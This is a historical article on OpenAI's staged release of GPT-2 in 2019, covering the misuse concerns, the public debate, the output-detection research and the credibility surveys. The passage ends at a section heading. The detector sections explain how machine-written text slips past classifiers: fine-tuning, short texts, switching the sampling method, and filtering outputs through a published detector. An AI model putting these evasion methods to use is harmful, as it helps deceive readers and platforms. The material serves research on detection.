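# OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, February to November 2019

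## February 2019: OpenAI publishes the 124M model and withholds the rest

GPT-2 is a computer program that writes text. OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory in San Francisco, built it in four sizes and announced it on 14 February 2019. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), said that OpenAI would publish only the smallest version because it feared people would use the largest to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. AI researchers at the time usually released a finished model with the paper about it, so the decision was controversial. Over the next nine months, OpenAI published the other three versions one at a time, a process it came to call staged release.

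### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford thesis on how AI laboratories share their research, describes the training as a guessing game in which the program receives a stretch of text, guesses the next word, and adjusts its internal numbers according to how good the guess was. These numbers are called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. The 2019 dispute was mostly about the weights, the file that holds the parameters at the end of training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it as they like, and the developer cannot take the file back.

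This kind of training doesn't require anyone to label the text by hand, so developers can use a great deal of it. OpenAI collected 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages and named the collection WebText. To keep out junk, it took only pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least 3 "karma", Reddit's score of approval. GPT-2's design was close to that of OpenAI's 2018 model, GPT, but the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, against 117 million for GPT, and was trained on more than ten times as much data.

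A developer can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts to give it a style or a subject. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, and the resulting model wrote reviews for a chosen star rating and product category.

A user types an opening, called the prompt, and the model gives every possible next word a probability. The program picks one word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The rule for picking the word is called the sampling method. For example, after "The cat sat on the", the model might give "mat" 50%, "floor" 30% and "sofa" 15%, and spread the last 5% over thousands of other words.

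- **Plain random sampling** draws each word exactly as often as its probability dictates. One time in twenty something odd gets in, which adds up over a page. Its other name is sampling at temperature 1, after a setting that makes likely words likelier still when it is lower and flattens the odds when it is higher.
- **Top-K sampling** keeps only the K most likely words and draws among them. With K = 2 that leaves "mat" and "floor", at 62.5% and 37.5%.
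- **Nucleus sampling** fixes a share of the probability instead of a number of words. With a threshold of 90% the program keeps the smallest group of top words that reaches 90%, here "mat", "floor" and "sofa". Where the model's prediction is firm the group is small, and where many words would do it grows.

OpenAI used Top-K for the samples in its announcement.

| Model, by corrected size | Label in early documents | Published |
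|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 14 February 2019 |
| 355M | 345M | early May 2019 |
| 774M | 762M | 20 August 2019 |
| 1.5B (the full model) | 1.5B | 5 November 2019 |

The same GPT-2 models have two sets of size labels because OpenAI miscounted their parameters. In a note in the GPT-2 code repository, OpenAI attributed the old figures to "an error" without explaining it. Someone probably used the vocabulary size of the older GPT. A model of this kind holds one row of parameters for each word or word fragment it can handle, and GPT-2 has 50,257 rows, while the older GPT had 40,478. Each row in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so subtracting the 9,779 extra rows reduces the count from 124 million to 117 million. The same subtraction, with the longer rows of the bigger models, turns 355 million into 345 million and 774 million into 762 million.

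### What came out and what did not

On 14 February OpenAI published the 124M model, code for generating text from it, and a technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training code and WebText.

OpenAI published the files under the MIT licence, a common licence that lets anybody copy, change and sell the software. It added a request to use GPT-2 responsibly and to label its text as machine-made. Shevlane doubts that this wording creates a legal duty, and knows of no attempt to enforce it. Any control OpenAI had came from withholding the other files, but the paper described the method and how to collect the data, so a competent team with money could rebuild them.

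### The reasons OpenAI gave

In the announcement, OpenAI named four misuses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated production of abusive or fake social media posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords). It added that there might be others nobody had thought of yet. People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI was worried about volume. It argued that GPT-2, along with recent work on synthetic images, audio and video, made such material cheaper to produce.

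OpenAI offered little evidence that the model could be misused. It showed samples and disclosed that it had picked them by hand. It estimated that the model produced reasonable text in about half of all attempts on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical subjects. It also reported failures, including repetition, sudden changes of topic, and descriptions of fires burning under water. The review generator came closest to demonstrating misuse. OpenAI did not test whether readers believed the fake news, or whether the model could be used for phishing or impersonation.

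Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, reassessed it in his newsletter in 2024. He conceded that OpenAI "didn't do enough experiments to justify each misuse", which made its view of the danger hard for others to trust. He also thought that he and his colleagues had been wrong to focus on what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology, because few groups had comparable skill and money. By his account, all four misuses did occur, but mostly years later, with much better systems that simple interfaces had made easy to use. In his view, low-grade text that people publish to earn money, which OpenAI had not listed, had been the most disruptive use so far.

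OpenAI also withheld the larger models to get AI researchers debating what they should publish, a reason that did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. In a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, academics and OpenAI staff had asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a finding for security reasons. In its Charter, a statement of principles from the same year, OpenAI had gone further and predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI quoted that line in February 2019 and said GPT-2 might be the beginning of this change. It pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had debated responsible publication for years, and offered its own decision as a case study.

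OpenAI called its decision to withhold the larger models an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, and claimed only that withholding the models would initially reduce the number of organisations able to do so, allowing time for discussion. It also acknowledged that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again after six months, and asked governments to start measuring the progress and social effects of such systems.

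### Who decided

Seven people signed the announcement: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. Radford, Wu, Dario Amodei and Sutskever had also written the technical paper, with Rewon Child and David Luan. Brundage, who came from the policy side, had led the report on malicious use. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the day after the announcement that Brundage had been heavily involved in the decision.

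The fullest inside account comes from Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff, who are identified by pseudonyms. A senior member, "Cameron", did not attribute the decision to a single moment or person. He said release decisions at OpenAI grew out of many people playing with a new program and talking about it. During 2018 staff began to call GPT-2 "deep fakes for text", and some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year he sat in an airport with GPT-2 on his laptop, generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. The results were so much better than before that he posted them to colleagues, noting which had come out on the first try, and the alarm grew.

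Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the default while the stakes were low. Cameron expected that in five years doing so would matter and the field would need the habit. Another reason was a January 2019 blog post in which Google researchers described Transformer-XL, a related model, and mentioned writing realistic long articles as an exciting use. Cameron and others concluded that the subject was about to become public anyway and that OpenAI should frame it first.

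*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an openly one-sided essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes passages about GPT-2 from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). In these passages, Radford collects the data while Dario Amodei and other safety researchers train larger and larger models. Amodei wanted a model good enough to discuss human values with people, so that his team could try training it with human feedback. He also says on his website that he led the development of GPT-2. Once the model existed, Hao writes, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, and Sam Altman, another of OpenAI's leaders, agreed. If that is right, Amodei saw holding models back as a condition of scaling quickly, and not mainly as a way to slow development.

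OpenAI later gave a different explanation. In a 2025 safety post, it wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump, and was practising for that moment. Brundage, who had left the company by then, objected in public. His answer to how much of the GPT-2 decision rested on such a jump was "None of it" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The 2019 record mostly supports him, since the announcement discusses spam and disinformation and doesn't mention a sudden leap. But OpenAI's word "practising" fits what Cameron told Shevlane quite well, although the staff were rehearsing for steady and rapid progress rather than a sudden jump.

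### The objections of 2019

Many researchers disputed that GPT-2 was dangerous. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was no evidence that it could pose the threats OpenAI described, and called the decision to withhold the full model the opposite of open. Others mocked the size of the advance. One researcher whom Shevlane quotes joked that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on WikiText-103, a test that uses Wikipedia articles, by 0.8 points of perplexity, "So it's dangerous now." Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, and a score of 18 is equivalent to choosing at random among 18 equally likely words. GPT-2 had scored 17.48, and the previous record was 18.3.

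Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), pointed to the LAMBADA result in the same table. In that test, the program has to guess a word that makes sense only in light of a long passage. The previous record was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score 1 to 2, where lower is better. This test is more relevant to a program meant to write coherent pages, and the result makes the joke look a little unfair. Zelikman granted that the gain came mainly from more data and computing power, and that little in the method was new. Neither score measures whether the text would fool a reader, though, so Anandkumar's objection stood.

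Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, accepted that misuse was possible but argued against secrecy. His open letter in the magazine, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), distinguishes destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout, so governments have to restrict the materials. A deception, however, loses most of its force once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later made such editing widely available, and society coped because everyone had heard of Photoshop. Zhang concluded that the way to protect the public from machine-written text was to let people experiment with it.

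Zhang also thought the samples flattered the model. OpenAI's main example was a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and Zhang thought such a silly prompt hid the nonsense that followed. Even so, the unicorns have one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. Radford soon pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. Zhang added a correction saying the real ones were much closer in quality to the unicorn story, which weakened this part of the letter somewhat.

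Zelikman replied to the Photoshop comparison that doubt about pictures does less harm than doubt about words, because pictures mostly illustrate what people tell one another in words. His main fear was astroturfing, the faking of popular support. In the American dispute over net neutrality, somebody had flooded the regulator with comments, but this was detected because the wording was nearly the same each time. GPT-2 could write any number of short, varied comments on any side of a question, and short comments do not need the coherence that Zhang found missing. Zelikman then asked what getting used to such text would involve. Sites could verify every user and lose anonymity, or people could trust only those they already knew and lose the open forum. I find no answer to this in Zhang's letter, which relies on general scepticism, but Zelikman had no experiment showing that such a flood was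 coming either.

Zhang also argued that withholding the model would damage research. Open models let scientists build on one another's work without starting from scratch, and let them check extraordinary claims. He said no AI laboratory had previously refused to open its work in the name of safety, and that if one as influential as OpenAI did so, others might follow. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date. Zelikman wanted OpenAI to share the model with some non-profit institutions under contract, and expected someone to rebuild it within months anyway. Their positions were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Zelikman also quoted Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, on the debate inside the laboratory. Cammarata said that people who began in favour of release tended to soften, though he was sad for the tinkerers who would now have to do without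 the model.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) asked whom withholding the larger models would stop, and estimated what it would cost to train GPT-2. The original GPT had needed 8 graphics processors for a month, so GPT-2, with ten times the parameters, should need about 80. A rented server with 8 processors cost $7.34 an hour, or some $5,300 a month. Ten servers would therefore cost about $50,000 for the month, and trial and error might double that. Alternatively, a team could buy 8 processors and train the model in ten months for around $20,000.

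At that price, withholding the model gained OpenAI at least a couple of months, which Howard thought worth having. Computer security researchers who find a flaw warn those affected before publishing the details, and he did not want AI to adopt a looser custom. But he most feared foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, and they could afford $100,000, while the small organisations and volunteers he counted on to build defences could not. Asked whether OpenAI should release the model, he answered: "Frankly, I don't know." His estimate is useful because it shows that withholding could only delay others, and that the delay fell hardest on the people building defences. The price kept falling, and by June 2024 *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a comparable model at around $20.

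The last charge was that OpenAI wanted publicity. Howard reported that this view was common among academics who worked on language, and Nolan recalls that OpenAI demonstrated the withheld model to selected news outlets. Shevlane explains that the suspicion was almost unavoidable because calling a model dangerous also implies that it is new and powerful. In a field where researchers compete for credit, and where university staff already resented the marketing of company laboratories, such a warning sounded like a boast. The interviews partly support the critics, since Cameron admitted that he wanted a symbol and wanted to frame the debate before Google did. But nothing in them suggests that the fear was invented. Staff had worried among themselves for months before any journalist heard of GPT-2, and Cameron said they expected the reception to be awful. These recollections come from people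 with a stake in the matter, but they are consistent with OpenAI having sought attention for its argument about publishing. It received that attention, and a good deal for its product as well.

### "Too dangerous to release"

The episode is remembered as OpenAI saying that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release". Soon after the announcement, Zhang wrote in The Gradient about a flurry of press reports using that phrase. It resurfaced in June 2026 as an accusation against Dario Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic. In July 2026 John Thickstun used a close variant, "too risky to release", in an article summarised in AInauten's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*. He repeated an old argument that OpenAI's loud talk of danger works as publicity because investors take it as a sign of power.

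OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was not releasing the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It did not use the word "dangerous", and it called the decision an experiment and said it might be mistaken. The short version, that OpenAI declared the model too dangerous to publish, therefore has the action and the motive right but leaves out the doubt.

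Still, the journalists had some excuse. In February 2019 OpenAI published only one small model and a paper, with no schedule for the larger models and no promise to release them. It committed only to discussing the strategy again in six months. When Brundage said in 2025 that OpenAI had released GPT-2 "incrementally, with lessons shared at each step", he was describing the year as it turned out.

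## May 2019: the 355M model, the output dataset and the detectors

In early May 2019 OpenAI updated its February announcement. It published the 355M model and a large collection of GPT-2's output, and began sharing the 774M and 1.5B models with outside partners. It also named two mechanisms, staged release and partnership-based sharing, that it planned to use for GPT-2 and, it hoped, for later systems. Staged release means publishing a family of models gradually, so that people can study each one, discuss its possible effects on society and see what happens before the next comes out. Partnership-based sharing means giving unreleased models to chosen researchers under a legal agreement. The partners worked on AI or security and wanted to prepare society for programs like GPT-2.

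### Why OpenAI published the 355M model

OpenAI accepted that the 355M model carried a higher risk of misuse than the 124M model, but judged the risk substantially lower than the full model's, which produced coherent text more easily. It also believed that many other groups could already train an equally good model, in which case withholding the 355M model would stop few of them. Howard had made a similar point about the full model in February.

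In deciding to release the 355M model, OpenAI said it had considered how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help this took, and demonstrations such as its own Amazon review generator. It had also considered how soon others might build and publish similar models, how people were known to be using GPT-2, and what other uses experts thought there might be. The remaining factors were the demand for useful applications and the views of experts and other interested parties.

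The list is sensible, but OpenAI did not quantify or weight any of its items, and said it was still uncertain about some of them. Readers could not tell from it why OpenAI was willing to release the 355-million-parameter model in May but not the 774-million-parameter one.

### When the release became a staged one

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to revisit its release strategy in six months and did not use the phrase "staged release". In May it called the 355M model the "next step in our staged release strategy", which retroactively made the February publication the first step. By November this was the standard account. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote: "We chose a staged release process, releasing the smallest model in February".

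OpenAI staff may have had such a plan in mind from the start, but it became public only in May, so GPT-2 is best treated as a test of staged release from that point. The plan gave no release dates. OpenAI hoped that research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish the larger models "in a timely manner", and promised a fuller analysis at the six-month mark. Brundage, listed sixth of seven names in February, was first of eight in May, which suggests that the policy staff had a larger part in this update.

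### The output dataset

Since February, outsiders had been able to generate text only with the smallest model. The output dataset gave them text from all four models, including the two they could not run. OpenAI generated 250,000 samples from each model by plain random sampling at temperature 1 and another 250,000 by Top-K sampling with K = 40, for a total of two million.

For comparison, OpenAI included 250,000 documents from WebText, a dataset it had withheld entirely in February. The documents came from the WebText test set, which OpenAI had not used to train GPT-2. Each set of machine-written text also has validation and test sets of 5,000 samples each, so researchers can tune a detector on one and test it on the other. Anyone who believed WebText contained their work could ask OpenAI to remove it.

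OpenAI added text from a full model that it had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, since people who wanted to avoid detection might also fine-tune their models. The dataset's lack of nucleus samples turned out to matter. Ari Holtzman and colleagues had developed nucleus sampling only after the February announcement.

### The first detectors

A detector is a program that classifies a text as written by a person or by a model. OpenAI published a simple one with the dataset and invited others to beat it. The program counts the words and the pairs of neighbouring words in a text, and gives less weight to those that appear in most documents (a scheme called TF-IDF). It then uses logistic regression, which learns a coefficient for each word and pair during training, positive if the item indicates a machine and negative if it indicates a person. The program multiplies each weighted count by its coefficient,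 adds everything up to get a score *s*, and converts the score into the probability that a machine wrote the text with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 means 50%, and the program labels anything above that as machine-written. It ignores meaning, as well as word order beyond neighbouring pairs.

Half of the test texts came from people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a note with the code, Clark, Radford and Wu reported these accuracies:

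| Model that wrote the text | Temperature 1 | Top-K 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355M | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774M | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5B | 74.3% | 92.7% |

At temperature 1, the detector recognised text from the 355M model as easily as text from the 124M model, but its accuracy was nearly 12 points lower on text from the 774M model. OpenAI didn't use this result to justify its choice in May, but it is some evidence for releasing the 355M model and withholding the larger ones.

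The detector did 6 to 18 points better on Top-K text than on temperature-1 text. Clark and colleagues thought this was partly because Top-K text has too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. But Solaiman and colleagues describe a study by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues in which people found Top-K text significantly harder to recognise as machine-written than text from the other two sampling methods. Someone who uses Top-K sampling to fool readers therefore makes the text easier for a program to detect.

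OpenAI also tried zero-shot detection, which needs no trained detector. This method uses GPT-2 to calculate a text's total probability and compares it with a threshold. The full model recognised Top-K text with an accuracy of 83 to 85% according to Solaiman and colleagues, or 81.8% according to the earlier note. Either way, it was less accurate than counting words. Top-K text is more probable than human writing, because Top-K sampling picks only likely words, but temperature-1 text is less probable than human writing. A defender who doesn't know the sampling method therefore doesn't know which side of the threshold to flag.

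Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of both methods. When OpenAI used the original full model to detect text from the version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, zero-shot accuracy on Top-K text fell to 76%. The word-counting detector fell further, from 92.7% to 70.2%. Clark and colleagues attributed about half of that drop to length, since reviews are shorter than web pages. They had found accuracy about 15% lower on texts of 500 characters. The rest of the drop is still worrying, because OpenAI had fine-tuned the model only to write reviews, not to evade detection.

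### The RoBERTa detector of November

On 5 November, OpenAI published the full model and a much stronger detector. OpenAI built the detector from RoBERTa, a Facebook language model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides of the gap. GPT-2 uses only the words that come before. Using the text on both sides helps a model judge an existing text, though it is of little use for writing one from start to finish.

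OpenAI fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, with about 125 million and 355 million parameters, to distinguish the full model's text from WebText documents. According to the documentation of OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*, the training text mixed temperature-1 and nucleus samples. Solaiman and colleagues put the detector's accuracy on text from the full model at about 95%.

They also examined how far such a detector depends on its training text. They trained the larger RoBERTa separately on twelve kinds of text, one for each combination of the four GPT-2 models and three sampling methods, and tested each resulting detector on all twelve. Each test used 5,000 WebText documents and 5,000 GPT-2 samples that had played no part in the training. Every text was 510 tokens long (tokens are words or fragments of words), or roughly 360 English words. These are some of the results for text from the full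 model:

| Detector's training text | Tested on temperature 1 | Tested on Top-K 40 | Tested on nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 774M, temperature 1 | 96.7% | 66.2% | 75.6% |
| 1.5B, Top-K 40 | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| 1.5B, nucleus | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

The detector trained on Top-K text was almost perfect on other Top-K text but no better than chance on temperature-1 text. It had probably learned to rely on the absence of rare words, and temperature-1 text has plenty of them. The detector trained on nucleus samples did well on all three kinds of text. For these samples OpenAI had varied the threshold at random between 80% and 100% of the probability, and a threshold of 100% is the same as plain random sampling. The detector had therefore trained on text with many degrees of truncation, which may be why it also worked on sampling methods it had not been trained on.

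Detection also depended on model size. A detector trained on the 124M model's temperature-1 text was right 99.2% of the time on that model's text but 85.0% on the full model's. Detectors trained on the full model's text transferred much better to the smaller models. The nucleus detector in the last row scored 96.7% on temperature-1 text from the 124M model. Defenders who had only the small public models were therefore at a disadvantage. The output dataset partly made up for this, but it lacked the nucleus samples that produced the most robust detector. Until November, only OpenAI, its partners and anybody who had rebuilt GPT-2 could generate those samples from the full-size model.

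Researchers disagreed about whether withholding large models protects anyone. Rowan Zellers and colleagues had built GROVER, a program similar to GPT-2 that writes fake news, and its largest version recognised text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. They argued that the best defence against such a generator was the generator itself, and that developers should therefore publish large ones. Solaiman and colleagues replied that publication also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. They had also found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa consistently beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equal capacity at detecting GPT-2 text. This suggests that defenders needed plenty of text from the large model but could use a different model to detect it. Zellers's argument for releasing models still had some merit, because a fixed collection of text cannot cover every sampling method or every fine-tuned version.

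Short texts remained hard to classify. The RoBERTa detector passed 90% accuracy at around 100 tokens, or 70 words, and training it on texts of random length improved its performance on shorter ones. Many reviews and social media posts are under 70 words, and so are many of the short public comments that Zelikman had worried about in February.

### Why 95% was not enough

Because people write most of the texts that a website receives, a detector is much less useful than its accuracy suggests. Suppose that a site checks a million texts, of which 10,000 (1%) are synthetic. A detector that misclassifies 5% of synthetic texts and 5% of human texts catches 9,500 synthetic texts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so only about 16% of its flags are right. With 0.1% errors, it catches 9,990 synthetic texts and flags 990 human ones, so about 91% of its flags are right. If *p* is the share of synthetic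 texts and *e* the error rate, the share of flags that are right is p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e].

OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in actual use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of generated text. The November detector was 95% accurate, so it made fifty times as many errors as 99.9% accuracy allows. OpenAI said it was not accurate enough to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as how long someone took to write a text or how many accounts share an internet address. GLTR, a tool built by Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues, helps human readers by highlighting unexpected words in a text. It raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%.

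A site can also judge accounts instead of single texts. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre, one of OpenAI's partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that GROVER detected only a small percentage of the output. But GROVER rarely flagged human text as synthetic, so even one or two flags in a hundred posts from the same source were grounds for suspicion. If a detector wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an account with 100 human-written posts will get two or more flags less than once in 200 cases. Two flags are therefore enough to start investigating an account, but not to remove a particular post.

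By publishing the detector, OpenAI also helped people who wanted to evade it. They could generate many versions of a text, run each through the detector and post only those that passed. OpenAI acknowledged that the release would help them, but went ahead to support research on detection. It didn't estimate whether detection or evasion would benefit more. In February it had faced a similar choice over the full model, with equally little evidence, and had withheld the model.

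### The detector on newer models

OpenAI had trained the detector to recognise GPT-2, and in later tests it detected little text from other models. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested the smaller version on 1,992 human passages, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, was between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the model and the kind of text. Chance is 0.5. With its threshold set to flag no more than 1% of human passages, the detector missed over 99% of the text from every model. Pangram, a commercial detector, missed 0.3% or less under the same limit.

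In the audit, OpenAI's detector flagged 95% of the human passages at a threshold of 0.5, a rate so high that something in the set-up may have caused it. The audit would be shaky evidence on its own, but another study with different texts reached much the same conclusion. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models from 2023 to 2026 rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts, OpenAI's detector caught a median of 0.1% of the rewrites, so it was about ten times as likely to flag a human abstract as a machine rewrite.

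The age of its training text explains much of this. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained new detectors on text from the same model they were tested on, the median detection rate was 99.9%. A detector trained only on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of those by GPT-5 and later OpenAI models. Detectors trained on one model's text did worse on another's the more the two models differed in vocabulary. OpenAI had seen a mild form of this problem in 2019, when changing only the sampling method could reduce a detector's accuracy to chance.

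The 2019 detector is still in circulation. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) includes both sizes in a toolkit for comparing detectors, where an old baseline does no harm. Its availability to schools is more of a concern. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh because an institution without a Kazakh tool could use them today. OpenAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.65 and flagged 22.7% of the human-written essays. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about seven students in a class of thirty who all did their own work.

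## August 2019: the 774M model, the research partners and the replications

On 20 August 2019 OpenAI published the 774M model, which has about half as many parameters as the full model. It released its promised six-month review of the strategy the same day, in the form of a technical report, the first version of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. OpenAI also published a template legal agreement that other laboratories could use to share unreleased models.

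### Why OpenAI went ahead

In its August post, OpenAI gave three findings from the previous six months. The most encouraging was that laboratories could coordinate their releases, though with difficulty. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by rebuilding it from the published description, and nobody had yet released a full-size copy. These conversations were awkward because they touched on private systems and it was often unclear whom to ask.

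The other two findings were reasons for caution. Readers in a Cornell University survey found GPT-2's news articles almost as credible as a real one, and detectors were well short of the accuracy websites would need. OpenAI wrote in its post announcing the release of the 774M model that the research on readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

OpenAI based its case for release on what people had done with the smaller models. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI had watched for malicious use and found no attempts, while developers had used GPT-2 to complete computer code, help with grammar and answer medical questions. This is evidence for release, but it comes from the 124M and 355M models, and the 774M model is more than twice the size of the larger one.

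OpenAI couldn't undo the August release, but it could still change its plan to publish the full model "in a few months". It said a finding from one of its research partners or malicious use of the 774M model could lead it to do so, but it didn't say how serious either would have to be.

### The four partners and their agreement

By August OpenAI had four research partners studying both the 774M model and the full model. Cornell was testing how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre was exploring how terrorists and extremists could use GPT-2 online. The University of Oregon was developing "bias probes", tests for bias in the model. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether detectors still recognise GPT-2's text after the model is fine-tuned on a specialised subject, and whether a detector built for one language model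 works on another.

According to Solaiman and colleagues, a partnership began when researchers sent OpenAI a proposal. OpenAI then negotiated the details with each institution, starting from a standard agreement. Under that agreement, partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial purposes and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to submit manuscripts 30 days in advance and could not publish without OpenAI's approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. The liability terms favoured OpenAI.

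The limit on refusals gave partners some protection, since OpenAI had no right to block a paper for being unflattering or for making the staged release look pointless. But most of the partners were studying safety. If Middlebury had found a cheap way to make GPT-2 write effective terrorist propaganda, that would have been the kind of result most likely to change OpenAI's plan, and also the easiest to suppress under the agreement. Computer security researchers who report a flaw usually give the company a deadline and publish once it passes, whether or not the company agrees, but OpenAI's partners had no such right.

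The Cornell researchers had closer ties to OpenAI than the agreement required. In the journal article based on the surveys, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) disclose that OpenAI gave them early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that Brundage worked there. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, paid for the work from her own research funds. She and Miles McCain also became co-authors of OpenAI's final report on GPT-2. The article's data and code are public, so others can check the analysis, but the study is not an outside audit because the team included a member of OpenAI's policy staff.

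There is much less public record of the work at the other two universities. "Cross-domain detection of GPT-2-generated technical text", by Rodriguez, Hay, Gros, Shamsi and Srinivasan, is probably the Texas work. The survey article *Text Generation* (2024) dates it to 2022, three years after the release decision. The subject fits, and the August report thanks Srinivasan, but nothing confirms that the paper came out of the partnership. A search found no publication from Oregon on the bias probes. In its November post, OpenAI described its evaluation of GPT-2's biases as in-house work.

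### Cornell's survey of hand-picked articles

Kreps and McCain gave GPT-2 the first paragraph or two of a May 2019 *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They recruited readers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each of them either the real article or a GPT-2 version, which always kept the newspaper's opening. Readers rated the story as very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible.

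In an article for *Foreign Affairs*, republished in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*, the researchers describe generating 20 texts with the public version of GPT-2 and keeping the three that seemed most convincing. The methods *Appendix* (2020) to the journal article lists their criteria as grammar and spelling, factual accuracy, and whether the text stayed on its subject. One of the weaker texts switched from Kim Jong Un to a long paragraph about a green Easter cake.

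In one group, 72% of readers judged the GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for the real *Times* article. Solaiman and colleagues give overall figures of about 66% for the 355M model and about 75% for the 774M and full models. The 72% is probably the best result among the three 355M texts, and the 66% their average. With about 125 readers per group and a 95% margin of error, the gap between 72% and 83% could be from about 1 to 21 points. The two larger models showed no clear gap. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, a summary published by the American Political Science Association, describes the larger models' texts as equal to the *Times* article in credibility, with one rated higher.

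News reports left out the qualifications. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* said that more than 70% of people who read GPT-2's text found it credible. MIT Technology Review wrote that readers believed the outputs to be genuine news nearly as often as *Times* articles. Neither mentioned that people had picked the outputs.

OpenAI defended the hand-picking as a simulation of how disinformation campaigns work, where a person generates many texts and selects a few. That is fair, but the selection changes what the survey measured. In February OpenAI had worried mainly about volume. A propagandist who keeps three texts out of 20 has to look through nearly seven for each one published. At two minutes each, that takes about 13 minutes per article, which is faster than writing one but far from automatic production.

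Selection also makes it harder to compare the models. A weaker model produces more bad articles, but the person choosing discards them, so the selected articles from a weak model and a strong one look more alike than their ordinary output. The 774M and full models might therefore have scored equally because they were equally good, or only because each could produce a few good articles for someone to select. Cornell ran a second survey before the November release.

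Kreps and colleagues say they filtered out errors such as calling the congressman Ted Lieu chairman of a nonexistent committee and explaining "DPRK" as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. But both errors appear in the 355M texts that the appendix reproduces as the ones readers saw. Unless the appendix reproduces the wrong texts, many readers accepted articles with glaring errors, so the survey measured whether a text looks like news at a glance, which may be all a propagandist on social media needs.

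The credibility figures rose between the 355M and 774M models and then levelled off. Similarly, the accuracy of OpenAI's first detector on plain random samples had fallen sharply between those two sizes and only a little more at the full size. Both measures are rough, and the survey used just three or four texts per model. But they suggest that the 774M release was the riskiest of the four and that withholding the full model afterwards gave rather little protection, a conclusion OpenAI did not draw in August.

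### The copies

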